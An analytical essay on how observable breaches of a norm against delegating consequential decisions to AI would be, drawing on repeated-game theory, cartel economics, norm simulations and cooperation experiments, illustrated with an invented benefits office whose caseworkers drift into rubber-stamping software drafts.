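# Observability of Breaches and a Norm Against AI Delegation

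## What would a norm against AI delegation forbid, and what would it mean to see a breach?

Public bodies and firms now use artificial intelligence in decisions about individual people, such as who gets a disability benefit, whose insurance claim succeeds, and which applicant reaches an interview. Sometimes the software only gathers documents, but in other cases it settles the decision. The latter is AI delegation, whether or not a human formally signs the decision. Some people would like a norm against it, at least for consequential decisions, which are those that materially affect someone's money, health, work, liberty or rights. Under such a norm, organisations would leave these decisions to humans even where AI could make them more cheaply.

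Parts of the idea are already law. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the Canadian government requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. A norm can cover more than a statute, but it depends on what people expect of one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), holds that a social norm exists only if enough people believe that it applies to a given kind of situation and expect enough others to follow it. They must also believe that others expect them to follow it and may object if they don't, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists under "normative expectations". Toothbrushing is a habit rather than a norm because most people do it whatever their neighbours do. An insurer that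 pays staff to read claims, however, will start to doubt that it should continue if its competitors let software do it.

A breach, or defection, occurs when one actor violates a restraint that the others are keeping. The term no longer fits once most of them have stopped keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large group of thieves joining an honest community. In time, nobody expects honesty or has a reason to practise it.

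### From advice to full automation

Engineers have spent decades grading the ways people and machines can share a decision. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts today's AI agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only at risky or pre-arranged points, and an observer watches and can switch the agent off. The paper lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open design question for the approver level.

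*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement differently, using the theory of computation. It treats the machine as a program that can ask a human questions, and counts a question as real if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count. A set-up with no real questions is "trivial monitoring", like a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In "endpoint action", the planner offers several routes and the driver's choice is the output. In "involved interaction", the program asks more than one real question, with no fixed limit, and the driver shapes the journey from the start.

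These schemes describe a system's design, but delegation also depends on how people use the system. A caseworker who can rewrite every draft may never change one. Four degrees of delegation are enough for a norm.

| Degree | What happens to a benefit claim | Who settles it | What the claimant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system summarises the file; a caseworker weighs the evidence | The caseworker | A signed letter |
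| Default usually accepted | The system proposes an outcome; the caseworker looks at the file and mostly agrees | The caseworker, if agreement comes from reading; the system, if it comes from habit | A signed letter |
| Rubber-stamping | The caseworker approves the proposal without exercising judgment on the case | The system | A signed letter |
| Full automation | The system issues the outcome | The system | A letter with a printed name, or none |

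The norm would permit advice and forbid both rubber-stamping and full automation. People would disagree about whether it forbids letting an AI set a default that they usually accept. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) propose that a person delegates when they adopt an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison of alternatives or reduced deliberation. Asking for background information does not count. This test seems right, but it depends on the quality of someone's thinking, which is hard for others to judge.

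Some writers use "delegation" in a more formal sense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability and states roles clearly. Delegation of that kind leaves a paper trail, but when people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, the records are misleading because they still name a human after authority has moved to the machine. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), calls such rubber-stamping "quasi-automation". In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, Wagner described people looking over an automated decision for "three to five seconds" so that the organisation could call the decision human and escape legal rules.

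Nevada's employment department, DETR, intends to have generative AI produce documents in contested cases for a human referee to review, and its plan shows how easily an office might drift into rubber-stamping. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), published on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, says that a referee who disagrees will revise the document and the department will then investigate the discrepancy. Referees can avoid that inquiry by agreeing with the AI. The post also points out that rubber-stamping is older than automated decisions, so a human signature never fully guaranteed human thought.

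### Why some people want the norm and others do not

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument for restraint. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do largely because they need people. People steer these systems openly through voting and consumer choice. They also have less visible influence because firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and officials can refuse an order. If AI replaces human labour and judgment, this dependence weakens, even when every AI system does what its owner asked. The paper draws a comparison with states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and can become more independent of them.

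Such a change can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind firms that cede control to AI, and states face the same pressure from rival states. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep it in others, as when companies use their new wealth to lobby against regulation. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

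*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The catastrophic ending may well depend on that assumption, but the competitive pressure to delegate does not, because an office with a backlog already has reason to use today's software.

Kulveit and colleagues consider, among other remedies, rules that mandate human oversight of critical decisions and cultural norms that favour human agency. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value such limits give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and countries that hold back may find that the most powerful economies belong to those that did not. They would also like to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, which requires that somebody can identify those decisions.

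Governments have taken up the language of human control too. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind a principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the plan. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

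- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn of the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027 (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). US President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

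The proposed compact is not a norm against AI delegation. Burnham's chief worry is AI that builds better AI without human involvement. A government that signed the compact could let a reliable, well-supervised system decide every welfare claim without obviously violating any of the four guardrails.

There might even be good reasons to delegate decisions to AI. Human decisions are often slow, inconsistent or wrong, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, though concerned about delegation, grant that AI advice can improve poor decisions and bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it. They want any comparison to specify its baseline, which for a benefit claim may be a tired caseworker and a wait of several months. Kulveit and colleagues concede that governments run largely by AI might deliver more efficient services and less petty corruption. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy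 and Susser (2019) think full automation may be the best choice for rote, low-stakes matters. They also think people may prefer it for some high-stakes matters, such as lotteries, where they want no human judgment of who deserves what.

A blanket norm would give up these benefits, and much of the loss would fall on claimants. Its defenders can reply that disempowerment comes from the accumulation of delegated decisions and can't be seen in any single one, so case-by-case comparisons will keep favouring the machine. Both sides may be right, in which case many breaches of the norm will look like improvements to the people nearby.

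### Four steps to seeing a breach

Observability is how far others can detect a breach, attribute it, prove it and make it known. An invented example of a benefits office shows how each step can fail. The office decides 400 disability claims a week and, like every other office in the country, has promised that a caseworker will decide each one. Reading a file properly takes 45 minutes, so the claims take 300 hours a week, which is full-time work for eight caseworkers. The office then buys software that reads the file, proposes an outcome and drafts the letter, and caseworkers are supposed to treat the proposal as advice. But a backlog builds up, managers set targets, and within months caseworkers are approving drafts in 20 seconds each. The week's claims now take a little over two hours, and the office has broken its promise without anyone there choosing to.

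A breach goes undetected if nobody outside the office notices a change. Claimants get the same letter with the same signature, and the reasons may be better written than before. If the software is about as strict as the caseworkers were, the refusal rate stays about the same. Replies come faster, but the office can attribute that to good management.

Suppose a charity collects refusals from three towns and finds the same odd sentence in dozens of them. It has detected a pattern, but it cannot yet attribute a breach to anyone. The offices might share a template. Caseworkers might decide for themselves and use a chatbot only to write the letter, in which case alleging a breach would be a false alarm. If the software did decide, the charity still has to work out whether to blame the caseworkers, the managers who set the targets or the ministry that chose the system.

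Proving a breach is harder still. If a caseworker leaks a log of the 20-second approvals, the office can answer that staff had read the files the day before, that simple claims need little time, and that every caseworker was free to overrule the draft. The last claim is true, but to rebut the other two, a critic needs evidence of what caseworkers were thinking. Courts have also only begun to settle what counts as a human decision. Chiodo and colleagues find that even someone examining the system itself would struggle to show that human involvement is real, because a machine may ignore or invert the human's answers.

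Finally, an auditor with full access might establish the breach beyond doubt and file a confidential report, and the office receives a private reprimand. The other offices learn nothing, so they neither object nor change what they expect of one another, and the norm consists of those expectations. Rumour can instead mislead them into believing that every office is cheating when only one is.

### Why a decision is harder to watch than a factory

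A decision is harder to observe than a missile or a uranium enrichment plant, which takes up space, needs special materials and usually stays in one place long enough for someone to photograph it. The decision happens in a computer or a person's head, and outsiders see only its output. In three of the four rows of the table above, that output is a signed letter to the claimant. Owning the software proves little, because the norm permits advice, and the same program on the same machine can give advice one day and settle claims the next.

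According to Bicchieri, where a norm forbids some behaviour, observers usually do not see that behaviour, and they cannot tell from its absence alone whether the norm is the cause. Some people also endorse a norm in public and break it in private. With AI delegation the two problems merge, because an office that complies and one that only pretends to comply can look the same from outside.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish between whether a human really has a say in particular cases and whether a human appears to. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where the human role is only apparent. (A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older form, like the shutter click of a phone camera.) They expect it to be common, because companies and agencies know that some users dislike dealing with a machine. It also muddles public debate, since citizens can hardly argue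 about whether to automate a field if they do not know that it has happened. A norm against AI delegation would give organisations another motive for this pretence, because a human signature would protect them from blame as well as reassure customers.

### Three hypotheses

Theory and experience with other kinds of restraint suggest three conditions under which a norm of this sort might hold:

- Restraint lasts longer when others can see breaches.
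- Restraint lasts longer when few actors have to keep it.
- Restraint lasts longer when a breach gains little.

The theory of repeated games gives a formal reason to expect visibility to matter, and research on norms gives all three hypotheses some initial support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that penalties generally work well in small groups whose members know one another, interact repeatedly and can easily monitor each other. Even there, someone has to take on the burden of punishing. The encyclopedia also describes Bicchieri's view that people who have learned a norm tend to follow it until the drawbacks clearly outweigh the benefits.

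The conditions are hard to separate, though, because a small group is easier to watch than a large one, and a big gain is a reason to hide a breach as well as to commit it. If a few well-watched actors with little to gain have kept a promise for decades, we can't tell which condition was responsible. The invented benefits office meets none of the conditions, since it is one of many offices, saves nearly 300 hours a week, and sends out the same letters as before.

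The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often follow a norm even when they are completely anonymous and the chance of being caught is close to zero. This suggests that visibility is not the only reason people comply.

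## Why should restraint depend on breaches being seen?

Some people keep a norm when nobody is watching, but an office with a backlog and a shrinking budget may need a stronger reason to keep it. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, look for such a reason by assuming that every actor cares only about its own payoff. Their standard model of a tempting breach is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two actors does better by breaching, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both breach than if neither does.

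Suppose two benefits offices have promised to leave decisions to caseworkers, and each receives a monthly score. If both keep the promise, each scores 10, partly because the public trusts the benefits system. If both let software decide, trust declines and each scores 6. If only one breaches, it scores 13, because it saves on wages while the other office keeps up the system's reputation and scores 4. In any single month, each office scores higher by breaching, whatever the other does. Repetition can change this. Kandori (2006), in *Repeated Games, Entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2nd Edition*, explains how self-interested actors can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome in a long relationship, because what they do today affects how others treat them later.

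### How much detection a promise needs

Suppose restraint collapses for good as soon as anyone notices a breach. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. Five numbers then determine whether the promise holds:

- c is the payoff per period when everyone restrains themselves (10 in the example).
- p is the payoff per period after restraint has collapsed (6).
- g is the extra gain from breaching in one period (3).
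- d is the weight an actor gives to the next period compared with this one (say 0.9).
- q is the detection rate, the probability that others notice a breach in a given period.

An office that breaches gains g at once. With probability q the others notice, and from next month on it receives p instead of c. It loses c − p next month, which counts d as much as a loss today, then the same again with weight d², and so on. The series adds up to d(c − p)/(1 − d), so the promise holds if

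g ≤ d · q · (c − p) / (1 − d)

In the example, an office loses 36 if the norm collapses. A breach that gains the office 3 is not worth that risk if the detection rate is at least 3/36, or about 8%. Deterring a breach that gains 12 takes a detection rate of at least 33%. The threshold is the same for an office that plans to breach every month, because it takes the risk again each time it gains.

These rates look modest, but they assume that nobody ever accuses an innocent office. Let f be the false alarm rate, the probability that an office gets flagged in a month when it kept its promise. A breach now raises the risk of collapse only from f to q, so the deterrent depends on the difference between them. There is also less to lose, since a false alarm may end the restraint anyway. The condition becomes

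g ≤ d(q − f)(c − p) / (1 − d(1 − f))

With a false alarm rate of 5%, deterring a gain of 3 takes a detection rate of about 17%, twice as much as before.

More actors make matters worse if a single flag against any of them ends restraint for all. With 3 offices and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of a wrongful collapse is about 14% a month. With 20 offices it is 64%. The same reasoning gives the detection rates that each case would require:

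| Gain from a breach | No false alarms | 5% false alarms, one office watched | 5% false alarms, 3 offices | 5% false alarms, 20 offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 17% | 26% | No rate is enough |
| 12 | 33% | 53% | 89% | No rate is enough |

With 15 or more offices, even certain detection cannot deter a breach that gains an office 3. The promise will probably collapse within a month or two whatever any one office does, so an office has little reason to protect it. Much of this trouble comes from the crude rule that a single flag ends the promise. Economists who studied cartels looked for better rules and also asked what determines q.

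### Secret price cuts

Firms that fix prices face the same dilemma, because each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that whether collusion works in an industry depends mainly on how well the firms can police their agreement, and that policing depends on information. Once rivals detect a secret price cut, they match it and the advantage disappears.

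Detection depends on how many people know. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, and a firm gives discounts to 100 customers, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is 63%. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. Stigler inferred that cartels keep to their agreed prices with many small buyers while secretly cutting them for a few large ones. Cartels should also work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every bidder then sees every price.

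This helps a norm against AI delegation less than it first appears to. A discount works only if the customer knows about it, whereas an office can save its caseworkers' time without telling any claimant. The invented benefits office of the previous section decides 400 claims a week. If each claim had a 1% chance of exposing the software, a week of rubber-stamping would have a 98% chance of coming to light. If the chance per claim is one in 100,000, a full year of delegation has only a 19% chance of exposure. The real chance may be lower still, because this calculation treats the claims as independent, and identical letters may all fail to arouse suspicion for the same reason.

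When nobody discloses a price cut, a cartel has to rely on circumstantial evidence. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to a dice game in which a player wonders whether the die is fair. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when 15 losses would be expected by chance, may be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is hard to explain that way. Cartel members can look for lost customers in the same way, since a price cut is pointless unless it attracts business.

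Stigler calculated how much business a firm cheating on a price agreement could take before its rivals became suspicious. In an industry with 10 firms and 100 customers, 90% of whom normally stay with their supplier, the firm could raise its sales by about 50% if each rival looked only at its own losses. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the limit fell to roughly 29%. However, pooling costs money, and one of the firms sharing information may itself be cheating. An insurer that used AI savings to cut premiums might similarly raise suspicion by gaining customers, but a benefits office doesn't compete for customers, so its breach wouldn't show up this way.

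Evidence of cheating must also be strong enough to withstand denials and false reports. Stigler expected a price-cutter to protest innocence or "blame a disobedient subordinate", and noted that buyers invent offers from rivals to get a better deal. A cartel that cannot police itself well can either set prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to areas where enforcement works.

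### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars can be part of a working agreement that nobody has broken, whereas Stigler had treated a price war as a sign that somebody had cheated. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, not one another's output. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak.

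The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they keep output low to raise profits. If the price drops below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time before returning to restraint. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds when the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

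No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, a state in which no firm gains by changing its own behaviour. Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes low. The firms know that their rivals haven't cheated, but they punish low prices anyway, because otherwise firms could safely overproduce and the agreement would no longer restrain them. Green and Porter illustrate this with an imaginary industry that checks prices weekly and has a ten-week price war about once a year. Those figures roughly match Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

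A temporary punishment would also help the benefits offices. Under the grim trigger, one flag ends restraint permanently, so the offices would eventually lose it. If a flag instead suspended restraint for ten months, they would keep their promise in about two thirds of all months in the long run. However, the detection rate needed to deter a gain of 3, with 5% false alarms and one office watched, would rise from 17% to between 21% and 22%.

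Green and Porter assume that the firms cannot single out a suspect, since a price war hurts all of them. They also assume that the industry is stable and that every firm sees the same signal, which game theorists call public monitoring.

### Making the punishment fit the evidence

There are endlessly many possible punishments, which might depend on anything that has happened so far. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990) found a way to search through them by reducing an infinitely long game to a series of one-period problems. Their central idea is self-generation. A set of long-run payoffs is self-generating if actors can achieve every payoff in it by choosing some action today and then moving, depending on the signal, to another payoff in the same set, and nobody can gain by deviating today. Every payoff in such a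 set is an equilibrium payoff.

They also found that actors need to use only the most extreme continuations, which they call the "bang-bang" property. If all actors behave alike, the best and worst available futures are enough. After a bad signal, the actors can hold a public lottery between carrying on and collapsing instead of choosing a medium punishment.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, course notes from MIT, works out how well this forgiving version of the grim trigger can do. Applied to the two benefits offices, the best average score is

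c − g · f / (q − f)

Suppose a single monthly signal covers both offices, and it looks bad 5% of the time when both comply and 20% of the time when one breaches. The formula gives an average of 9, compared with 8.8 under the unforgiving grim trigger and 10 under perfect monitoring. If a breach made the signal look bad 50% of the time, the average would rise to almost 9.7. The formula does not contain d, so once actors are patient enough for the scheme to work, more patience does not raise the average, and only better evidence brings it closer to 10.

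The loss arises because a bad signal implicates both offices equally, so any punishment must fall on both. Suppose instead that each office has its own monthly flag, with the same error rates, and that a flagged office pays the other a fine of 20. A breach raises the expected fine by 15% of 20, or 3, which cancels the gain from breaching. An office that complies still pays by mistake one month in twenty, but it receives mistaken fines just as often, so both offices average 10. A flagged office is better off paying the fine, because refusing would end the arrangement and cost it 36.

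This difference between destroying value and transferring it is central to the best-known result in the field. Folk theorems state that sufficiently patient actors can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on them. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a version for noisy public signals. Its central condition is that, for any two actors, no deviation by one produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other.

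According to Wolitzky, others can detect a breach only if each actor's possible actions leave statistically different traces, and they can attribute it only if the traces also differ between actors. With two actors who each have two choices, attribution requires at least three possible signals, so a plain "good" or "bad" is too coarse. A memo on the theorem, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), quotes the three economists' remark that Green and Porter's equilibria are inefficient "only because they are symmetric". A cartel able to treat its members differently could avoid most of the inefficiency.

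National statistics showing that benefit refusals had become faster and more uniform would resemble the market price in Green and Porter's model. They might show that some offices were delegating decisions to AI, but not which ones. With only this evidence, any punishment for breaking the norm would have to fall on every office, including those that had not delegated.

### Patience cannot always make up for weak evidence

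The folk theorem holds the quality of the evidence fixed while patience grows without limit, so even a barely informative signal is eventually enough. Real organisations have limited patience, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, worked out how patience trades off against the quality of evidence. In any equilibrium, the gain from a deviation is at most the square root of the product of three terms: d/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor; the detectability of the deviation; and the variance of the actor's payoff. The variance matters because a threat deters only if payoffs depend on the signals.

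For a simple flag, detectability equals (q − f)² divided by f(1 − f), where q is the chance of a flag after a breach and f is the chance without one. If a breach raises the chance of a flag by 12 percentage points, detectability is about 0.30 when innocent offices are flagged 5% of the time and about 0.08 when they are flagged 25% of the time. It falls because an extra flag is weaker evidence of a breach when flags are common. When detectability is much smaller than 1 − d, cooperation is impossible however the actors design their punishments.

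Large groups face a stricter version of this limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, show that cooperation fails if the information available per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future. Schemes that reward or punish everyone together need far more favorable conditions because, as Wolitzky's lectures explain, one member's breach in a large group hardly ever changes whether the number of bad signals crosses the threshold for punishment.

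The form of the evidence also matters. Wolitzky describes a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce about actors who check for news so often that most checks turn up nothing. If the occasional news is bad, such as a leak, and breaches make it more frequent, the group can maintain cooperation by reacting to it. If the news is good, such as a commendation that careful work makes more likely, a group whose members all behave alike cannot cooperate at all. It would have to punish the absence of good news, which over a short interval is almost no evidence of a breach. Exposure of AI delegation would probably come as bad news, through whistleblowers or botched letters, which is the more favourable case for maintaining restraint.

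### When each actor sees something different

In Stigler's cartel, each firm knows only its own sales, so monitoring is private. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to the lack of any common information. Without it, the actors may disagree about whether a punishment is due.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, uses a game of only two periods to show how badly this can go. In a version with the benefits offices, each office has a private informant in the other, and the two informants make mistakes independently. Next month the offices will either continue cooperating or stop, and each wants to do what the other does. One day the informant in office B tells office A that B has breached.

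If A believes the arrangement works, it expects B to have complied, so it concludes that a report of a breach is a mistake. A also can't infer from the report what B has heard. B probably expects cooperation to continue, and if A breaks it off alone, both lose. So A ignores the report. But B can foresee this, so it breaches. Cooperation would survive if the informants were perfect. But Wolitzky proves that if each office has a single best choice at every point, both breach in the first month, even if the informants are 99.9% accurate.

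Theorists have found several solutions. If both informants rely on the same newspaper, their reports will nearly always agree and the situation is almost public. The actors can also announce publicly what they have seen, though they then need a reason to be honest. In other solutions, the actors choose partly at random. In one type, each actor responds to bad reports just often enough to leave the other indifferent between complying and breaching, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen. Using related methods, Sugaya proved a folk theorem in 2022 for very general kinds of private monitoring.

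These results show that cooperation under private monitoring is possible in principle, but it is doubtful that organisations could find such strategies. Wolitzky points out that an indifferent actor has no real reason to punish after one report and not after another, and that a slight preference either way might upset the scheme. More practically, publishing evidence can help sustain a norm against AI delegation even if it makes nobody's information more accurate. If an auditor writes privately to each office, every office may know about a breach but doubt that the others know, a doubt that a public report removes.

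Private information is less of a problem if people punish indiscriminately. Wolitzky discusses groups whose members meet a new, anonymous partner each period and see only what that partner does. They can still cooperate if anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so that the breach spreads and eventually reaches the person who began it. But a few members who always cheat can ruin this arrangement. Large online markets rely instead on records of past behaviour.

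### Who takes the trouble to punish?

So far punishment has meant giving up restraint, which a self-interested actor may be glad to do. But when someone objects to a particular breach, the burden falls on them while everyone else shares the benefit. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a computer simulation of this problem, called the norms game, with the chance of being seen as an explicit parameter.

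*Axelrod's metanorms models* describes a game with 20 players, each with levels of boldness and vengefulness between 0 and 7. A player who gets an opportunity to breach knows the chance of being seen, and breaches if their boldness exceeds that chance. Vengefulness sets how likely players are to punish a breach they see. According to Mintz-Woo (2010), a player who breaches gains 3 points and every other player loses 1, while a player who is punished loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. More successful players have more offspring in the next generation, and occasional mutations introduce new strategies.

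With these payoffs, a little vigilance is enough to make breaches a losing choice. Each of the 19 other players can take away 9 points, so a breach loses points on average once each of them has about a 1.8% chance of both seeing and punishing it. But punishing takes 2 points from the punisher, so players who leave it to others do better and have more offspring. Vengefulness can therefore decline until boldness is an advantage again.

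Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees a breach and doesn't punish it. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, rebuilt the simulation and found that the metanorm led to high vengefulness quickly and predictably. Without it, boldness usually stayed low, but a mutation sometimes seemed to lead to a population in which everybody breached the norm. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, re-examined the assumptions behind earlier tests of the model and studied how its norms collapse.

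Axelrod thought it critical that people who punish breaches also tend to punish those who tolerate them. A course handout from MIT notes that his simulation used one number for both tendencies, so it could not test what happens when they differ. They might well differ in practice. A professional association could condemn an insurer that automates its refusals and still hesitate to condemn the insurers that knew and kept quiet. A metanorm also requires others to see who noticed a breach and did nothing, which is often harder than seeing the breach.

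### Where organisations that use AI differ from the models

All these models assume that the collapse of restraint hurts the actor who caused it. This is clearly true of a cartel, where every member loses profits. But a benefits office might lose nothing if all offices delegated, because the harm would fall on claimants or society. If each office lost 1 point a month after a collapse instead of 4, deterring a gain of 3 would take a detection rate of 33% instead of 8%, even without false alarms. If offices lost nothing, no detection rate would be enough, and someone outside the group would have to impose a penalty.

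In the models, a breach is also a decision that the actor knows it has made, but the invented office with its 20-second approvals drifted into its breach. Threats have little effect on a manager who believes the caseworkers are still deciding, unless they give the manager a reason to check.

Green and Porter's firms can return to low output whenever a price war ends. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't do the same, so punishments meant to be temporary, which make the promise more durable in theory, may become permanent. Green and Porter also assume a stable industry, whereas AI is changing. AI systems are getting cheaper and better, which raises g, and their imitations of a caseworker's letter are getting more convincing, which lowers q. A promise that satisfied the inequality last year may therefore no longer satisfy it.

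Wolitzky notes that standard repeated games suit situations with a few sophisticated players and a clear starting date, such as a cartel. Employers and insurers that might use AI are numerous, and new ones keep appearing.

Even where the conditions hold, the theory shows only that restraint can last. The same games nearly always have another equilibrium in which everyone breaches from the start because each expects the others to. Self-interested actors could keep a wider range of promises if breaches were easier to observe, but better observability does not determine whether they will make any.

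## Do people keep cooperating when they see each other's actions poorly?

Economists have tested these ideas on students who play the prisoner's dilemma for money. In a typical session, a computer pairs the students anonymously, and in each round both choose to cooperate or to breach, usually under neutral labels such as A and B. After every round, a random draw decides whether the game continues or the students start again with new partners. The chance of another round, such as 90%, serves as the weight d in the previous section's formulas, since people who expect a game to end soon have less reason to preserve cooperation.

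### How much noise cooperation survives

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied the quality of the evidence and kept the payoffs fixed. Their 240 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, earned 25 points each in a round if both cooperated and 16 each if both breached. If only one breached, that subject earned 28 and the partner earned 15. After each round, both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. A random error shifted this number up or down. The error had a standard deviation of 1.4 points with low noise and 14 with high noise, which was large enough to obscure a difference of 2. Subjects learned their earnings only when the game ended, so they could not use them to work out what a partner had done.

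The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players achieved, where 0% means both always breach and 100% means both always cooperate. The theoretical maximum is the largest share that self-interested players could achieve in an equilibrium where both follow the same strategy and base it on the shared signal.

| What subjects saw | Theoretical maximum | Actual result |
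|---|---|---|
| The partner's choice, exactly | 100% | 85% |
| A signal with low noise | 95% | 77% |
| A signal with medium noise | 49% | 70% |
| A signal with high noise | 0% | 47% |
| The partner's choice, exactly, but with a new partner every round | 0% | 42% |
| Nothing | 0% | 27% |

Payoffs fell as noise rose, which supports the theory. But subjects earned less than the theory's maximum when the evidence was good and more when it was poor. Some cooperation is common even between strangers who meet once, and Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that encourage it. Behaviour moved towards the theory with experience, since cooperation rose during a session in the three versions where an equilibrium could support it and fell in the other three. But most of that change came within the first three games, and cooperation never disappeared.

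Occasional errors may not reduce cooperation. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had a computer reverse some of the moves intended by 384 subjects at Harvard. Subjects knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's breach was deliberate. When cooperating meant giving up 2 points so that the partner gained 8, subjects cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with one error in sixteen moves and 59% with one in eight. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one repeat of the study, which succeeded.

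Private signals also reduce cooperation less than theory suggests. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared exact information with noisy public signals and noisy private ones, and found cooperation in all three cases. In a 2015 version of the paper, with 206 subjects at New York University and signals that were wrong 10% of the time, experienced subjects cooperated in 46% of choices with exact information, 58% with public signals and 46% with private ones. Subjects with private signals therefore cooperated as often as those with exact information, even though cooperation under private monitoring is supposed to need complex, partly random strategies. The payoffs may matter, since *Private Monitoring Revisited* reports that public signals produce more cooperation than private ones only when the cost of cooperating is high relative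 to its benefit.

People cooperate less when the noise is heavy. In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016), 108 subjects in Tokyo received private signals of their partner's actions. They cooperated 67% of the time when the signals were 90% accurate, and 36% of the time when the signals were 60% accurate, which is only 10 points better than chance.

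### Giving the benefit of the doubt

If signals are wrong 10% of the time, two people who use the grim trigger and never breach will still stop cooperating after about five rounds on average. Under the conditions of the New York experiment, they would get only 37% of the gain from cooperation. With tit-for-tat, each person copies the partner's last apparent move, so one false signal can start a long series of retaliations.

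People can avoid this by being lenient or forgiving. A lenient strategy does not always punish a single bad signal. It may wait for two or three in a row, or ignore some at random. A forgiving strategy returns to cooperation after a punishment. Tit-for-two-tats is both, because it breaches only after two bad signals in a row and cooperates again as soon as a good one arrives. A grim trigger that waits for three bad signals is lenient but unforgiving.

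A short calculation shows why waiting helps. Suppose again that signals are wrong 10% of the time, and that errors are independent.

| Bad signals in a row before punishing | Average wait before punishing an innocent partner | Average wait before punishing a partner who always breaches | Chance of punishing a single breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 rounds | 1.1 rounds | 90% |
| 2 | 110 rounds | 2.3 rounds | 17% |
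| 3 | 1,110 rounds | 3.7 rounds | 2.5% |

Waiting for a second signal makes wrongful punishment eleven times rarer and delays punishment of someone who always cheats by just over one round. The same rule would help the benefits offices in the previous section. With 20 offices, waiting until the same office is flagged two months in a row would cut the monthly chance of a wrongful collapse from 64% to about 5%.

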